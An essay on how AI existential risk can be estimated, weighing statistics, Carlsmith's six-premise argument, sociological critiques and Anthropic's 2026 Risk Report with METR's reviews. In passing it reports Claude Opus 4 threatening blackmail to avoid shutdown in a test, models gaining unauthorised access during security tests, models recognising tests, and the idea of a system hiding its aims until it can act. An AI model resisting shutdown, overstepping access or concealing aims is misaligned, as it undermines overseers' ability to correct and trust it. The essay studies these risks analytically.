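Suppose engineers run an AI system 300 times on a task where it could do serious damage, and it never does any. If the system failed in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Statisticians therefore give 1% as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the engineers can be fairly sure that the system doesn't fail more often than that. But it may still fail once in 200 runs, which would mean 5,000 failures a day if people ran it a million times a day.

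The record is even less useful for choosing between two theories. Say a manager thinks it equally likely that the system never fails and that it fails once in 1,000 runs. On the first theory, 300 clean runs are certain. On the second, their probability is 0.999^300, or about 74%. The clean record therefore raises her confidence that the system never fails from 50% to 100/174, or about 57%. She would need roughly 2,900 clean runs to reach 95%.

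This arithmetic limits every method that relies on how often something has happened. It limits an ANT researcher who waits for traces as much as a statistician who waits for failures.

A longer record helps only if the trials are alike. After 20,000 safe blasts at Oppau, the same formula would have put the risk below about 1 in 6,700 per blast, which may well have been right for the fertiliser BASF used to make. AI companies release new models every few months, so a record from one model may not apply to the next. A model can also sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use, so it may behave differently in each.

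### Six premises multiplied together

Risk analysts try to go further by breaking a catastrophe into steps and estimating each one. The best-known attempt is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much of the research on AI risk. He gave a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true:

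1. People will be able to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what having power would do for them (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
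4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Latour similarly broke the history of the Kodak camera into stages, but he knew how each one had turned out. Carlsmith had to estimate probabilities for stages that hadn't happened yet, and his result is sensitive to those estimates. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives an overall probability of about 12%, and subtracting ten gives about 2%.

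He wrote that readers should hold the numbers "very lightly". He worried that people hesitate to call any claim almost certain, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower overall probability. He also worried that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six claims were false. He admitted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who were unusually worried about it, and that he found this hard to correct for. Few forecasters volunteer this kind of information, which an ANT researcher would want to know about any forecast.

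He used numbers anyway because he thought they make disagreement more productive. Someone who rates the third claim at 5% and accepts his estimates for the others ends up below 1%, and both sides then know to argue about that claim.

Many later estimates are not low. In September 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25%, though he didn't say this meant extinction. The same month, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superintelligence with methods like today's would kill everyone. In August 2026, however, Anthropic rated as low the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims nobody intended. This doesn't contradict Amodei's estimate, because the rating covers the models Anthropic had in July 2026 and he was talking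 about everything that may follow.

Academic papers disagree at least as much. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews one paper that argues AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another that suggests AI agents built on language models could help reduce the risk to about 0.05%.

### Power-seeking without the apocalypse

*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality*, published in the sociology journal *Thesis Eleven* in June 2026, takes the idea of power-seeking from this literature but rejects the idea of a catastrophe. It accepts Barry's complaint that ANT neglects whatever has left no record, and concedes that future states of power "produce no observable traces because they have not happened and may never happen".

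The article's remedy is to add "seek power" to Latour's list of things that objects can do, which includes authorise, allow, encourage and forbid. An actor seeks power in this sense if what it does now tends to give it more ability to act, or more control over others, later. The examples include warships and draft laws. A researcher would still begin with present traces, but she could use them to infer where an actor is heading and ask who is helping it get there.

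The article's main case is the chatbot. AI companies expect their models to improve with more data and computing power, so each chatbot is a poor version of one that doesn't exist yet. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can deteriorate, so companies need fresh text from people, which a chatbot can supply by keeping them talking. Chatbots flatter their users, remember earlier conversations and sound attentive. The article cites American research in which people who used more flattering chatbots trusted them more and were less likely to apologise for abusive behaviour.

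This account is useful because it shows how a flattering tone, which looks like a matter of style, could connect a lonely user to a data centre that nobody has built. A researcher could also check part of it by measuring how much of what users type ends up in later models.

*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* is much more critical of the idea of existential risk. It compares the imagined superintelligence to gods, demons and wizards. It notes that Open Philanthropy supported several of the main papers, including Carlsmith's, and that its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, worked for Anthropic and was married to one of its founders. It also argues that language models reproduce statistical patterns in human text and are poorly suited to solving open mathematical questions without human help.

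### Whether ANT supports the dismissal

Hardly any of this follows from ANT. Callon accepted the rule that analysts should explain winning and losing views in the same terms. The article explains belief in existential risk by money and old stories, but it bases its own disbelief on how neural networks work. A study that followed Callon's rule would also examine who funds doubt and which old stories, perhaps including the boy who cried wolf, make doubt attractive.

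The point about statistics fits ANT even less well. In 2025 Anthropic reported a simulated test in which Claude Opus 4 had access to emails suggesting that an engineer was having an affair, and threatened to reveal it to avoid being shut down. The article replies that the training data is full of human writing about blackmail and that the test let the model choose only between blackmail and accepting its replacement, and concludes that the threat had no motive behind it. Its criticism of the test is fair, since a scenario built to produce blackmail can't show how often a model would resort to it in ordinary use.

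But ANT has never required actants to have motives. Callon attributed none to the scallops he studied, and a speed bump slows cars without having any. By Latour's test, a threatening email is an actant if it changes what the engineer does. The article's definition of power-seeking doesn't require a motive either, so the lack of one can't distinguish a harmless chatbot from a dangerous system. Carlsmith thinks an AI system might harm people simply because they were getting in the way of its objectives, and he doesn't assume that it would hate them.

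The claim about mathematics is easier to check, and it was out of date within four months. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In December another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) notes that the main result comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People still chose the problems and typed the prompts, but that isn't help with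 the mathematics.

The article also appeals to the theoretical limits of computation. Some problems are beyond any computer, and others would take too long to solve in practice. As far as anyone knows, people can't solve these problems either, and taking control of a power grid doesn't require solving any of them.

None of this shows that AI will seek power. The mathematical results bear mainly on the first of Carlsmith's claims, about what AI systems will be able to do. Someone could accept that models do excellent mathematics and still give the third claim a probability near zero. To raise that probability, they would need evidence about how AI systems behave, which a comparison with wizards doesn't provide.

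### Who gains from a warning

Vertesi and colleagues, who count talk of safety among their decoys, reach a similar conclusion by asking whom it benefits. "Safety" can mean that a product works reliably, treats people fairly or won't exterminate them. Companies use whichever meaning suits the audience, telling investors that their product differs from its rivals' and the public that somebody responsible is in charge. A company that says AI might destroy humanity can present itself as the one best placed to prevent this while it continues to build AI.

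They also object that the people who judge these risks will suffer least from AI. That is true of harms like polluted air or a lost job, but less true of extinction, which would also kill the executives who judge the risks.

Vertesi and colleagues point out that most of Anthropic's leaders left OpenAI because they thought it took existential risk too lightly, and that a reputation for safety then became part of what Anthropic sold. When a company gains from a forecast, that is a reason to seek an independent assessment, but it is weak evidence about whether the forecast is true.

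The arithmetic of the 300 trials also applies here. If a company would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, because warnings attract investors, its warning isn't evidence either way, and someone who started at even odds should stay there. She should go below even odds only if warnings are more common when the danger is imaginary, and knowing who benefits from them doesn't establish that.

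Companies can also benefit from saying that the danger is small. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from Anthropic's models in summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Karnofsky, one of the co-authors, had earlier written an article called *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. If his ties to the industry explain both the article's warning and the report's reassurance, they don't explain much about either document.

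### How forecasts become believable

Bareis and colleagues are more interested in how forecasts of catastrophe persuade people. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many calculated dates or probabilities, and almost none discussed the chips, investment and politics that AI depends on. The reviewers argue that numbers make forecasters seem objective, and that stories of a sudden takeover make readers feel they have little time to act. They call such forecasts performative because they can change what people do.

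ANT is well suited to tracing how a warning about AI spreads. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation, collected signatures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament. The Center also helped to draft a Californian bill on safety tests for AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A researcher can follow the warning from the statement to the parliament and the bill, asking at each stage what the people who passed it on hoped to achieve.

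Bareis and colleagues go further and describe these futures as "wishful worries" more than plausible trajectories, but their evidence doesn't establish that. They say that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, and if the arguments in 81 papers are bad, a reader should trust the papers less without concluding that the danger is small. Because they searched only peer-reviewed work, they also left out reports like Carlsmith's, which does discuss competition between companies, product recalls and regulation.

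Their complaint about missing infrastructure is more helpful. One of the exceptions they found was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that AI's growth will run into physical limits as transistors become harder to shrink. Someone who had traced a training run through chips, packaging and electricity could test that argument, and the result might not support the sceptics. OpenAI's demand for electricity has grown quickly, because a company that can't get much better chips can still rent many more of them.

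### Why structural power doesn't supply the odds

An account of structural power would fill some of the gaps in an ANT study of AI risk. It could explain why the people exposed to a failure have so little say in whether a company takes the risk, and why even a cautious company might take it. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building a system safely. A company that pays it may fall behind one that doesn't. Marx had this kind of competitive pressure in mind when he called capitalism impersonal. It gives a structural critic some reason to think a catastrophe is more likely, though Vertesi and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

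Competition would push companies to release risky systems whether the chance of disaster was one in ten or one in a million. Which figure is closer depends on how often training produces systems that seek power, and on whether engineers would notice one in time to stop it. Nobody can learn either of those things from who owns the data centres. Critical realists can discuss a danger that hasn't yet appeared, but they still need some way to estimate how likely it is.

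### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

How much an investigator can trace also depends on how the catastrophe would happen. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an *accumulative* one. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived destroys it.

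*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could lead to catastrophe without a takeover, a plan or any AI system that seeks power. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions will have less reason to care what people want, much like states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to resist losing it in the next, since those with less economic power have less political power.

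The food-packing plant is a small example. Its owner could wait, but eventually he needed to hire somebody. If machines packed the food, the job-seeker would have nothing left to bargain with.

A gradual catastrophe would leave traces for years. An ANT researcher could visit a ministry every year and count the decisions that still need a person's agreement. She could also use payrolls and tax receipts to measure how much the government relies on people's work, and might notice a decline before anyone complained.

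She might still not see the overall effect. Each change could be popular because it shortened a queue, and nobody would record it as disempowerment. Nobody would put the numbers in one table without first suspecting that they were related. She also couldn't tell from the first ten years whether the decline would stop at a harmless level, because no society has gone through the whole process. Oil states are an imperfect comparison, since their rulers still need soldiers.

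A sudden takeover would be harder to investigate beforehand. Carlsmith thinks weaker systems might fail first in ways that frighten people into recalls, new laws or bans. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of one seeking power in the way Carlsmith feared. Earlier, smaller incidents can leave evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

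A capable system with long-term aims might behave well for years because acting on them early would risk discovery, a difficulty Carlsmith also raises. Its record would then look the same as a safe system's, as would the record of an AI system with a secret loyalty.

So ANT can contribute more to the study of gradual catastrophes than to the study of sudden ones, but its users needn't choose between the two. Kasirzadeh argues that gradual damage determines whether a society survives a sudden shock. *From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* dismisses sudden catastrophe as fantasy, but the chatbots it describes gain influence as people come to depend on them, which would easily fit the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

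### Preparing without a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should stop relying on probability estimates for AI existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can work from similar past events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. There are no similar past events, and nobody has a theory of AI as reliable as the physics of asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, which they don't consider a good enough reason to impose burdensome restrictions on everyone else.

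In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning measures that would limit the damage whichever forecast proves right, such as stronger defences for computer networks, protection for whistleblowers and better reporting of incidents. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, partly because one failure could then do more harm. Vertesi and colleagues cite them as critics of talk about superintelligence, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research and call societal resilience the most neglected defence.

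ANT helps here because a researcher can find out whether a hospital still has paper forms and staff who know how to use them. But planning for resilience still requires estimating probabilities. A government with a limited budget has to choose between protecting the power grid and paying inspectors to watch training runs, and its choice will depend on whether it puts the chance of a takeover at 10% or considers it negligible.

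Some choices also can't be undone. Publishing the weights of a powerful model might help people defend themselves and reduce the control a few companies have over AI, but nobody can recall the copies. Whoever publishes the weights is betting that the danger is small enough to accept, even if they won't estimate its probability. A society can't recover from an existential catastrophe, so resilience helps only if it prevents one.

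### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

The rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of a black box, because ministers and journalists can repeat that the risk from misaligned models is "low" without knowing how the company reached that judgement. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the previous rating was "very low" and that Anthropic's report is 186 pages long.

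Eight main claims support the rating. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this second claim partly on its experience with earlier models, and a foreman at Oppau could have relied on past experience in the same way. Anthropic lists this danger among the assessment's limitations, since relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It adds that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The document also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, one of the systems assessed.

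Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought "low" was probably the right rating for the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they found the case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

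The reviewers didn't use ANT, but they did what ANT does well. They examined a settled statement and found which of the reasons behind it mattered most. This is useful because a rating that depends on the models' limits may stop being true when Anthropic trains a more capable model, even if every safeguard stays in place. An official who had read only that the risk was "low" would not know to ask about the next model.

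An ANT researcher would examine the review in the same way. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. They say it removed nothing and that its comments led to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. Readers know about the veto power because the reviewers disclosed it. If a company blocked a review, outsiders might never hear of it, and the published reviews would be more favorable than the full set.

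A second review examined the danger that AI might automate AI research, and drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the previous report's section on the same danger didn't adequately support its conclusion.

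These reviews leave a record of who saw which evidence and how far it supported the rating. To agree with the "low" rating, the reviewers also had to estimate what models of that ability could do if they turned against the people using them, which no document could have recorded.
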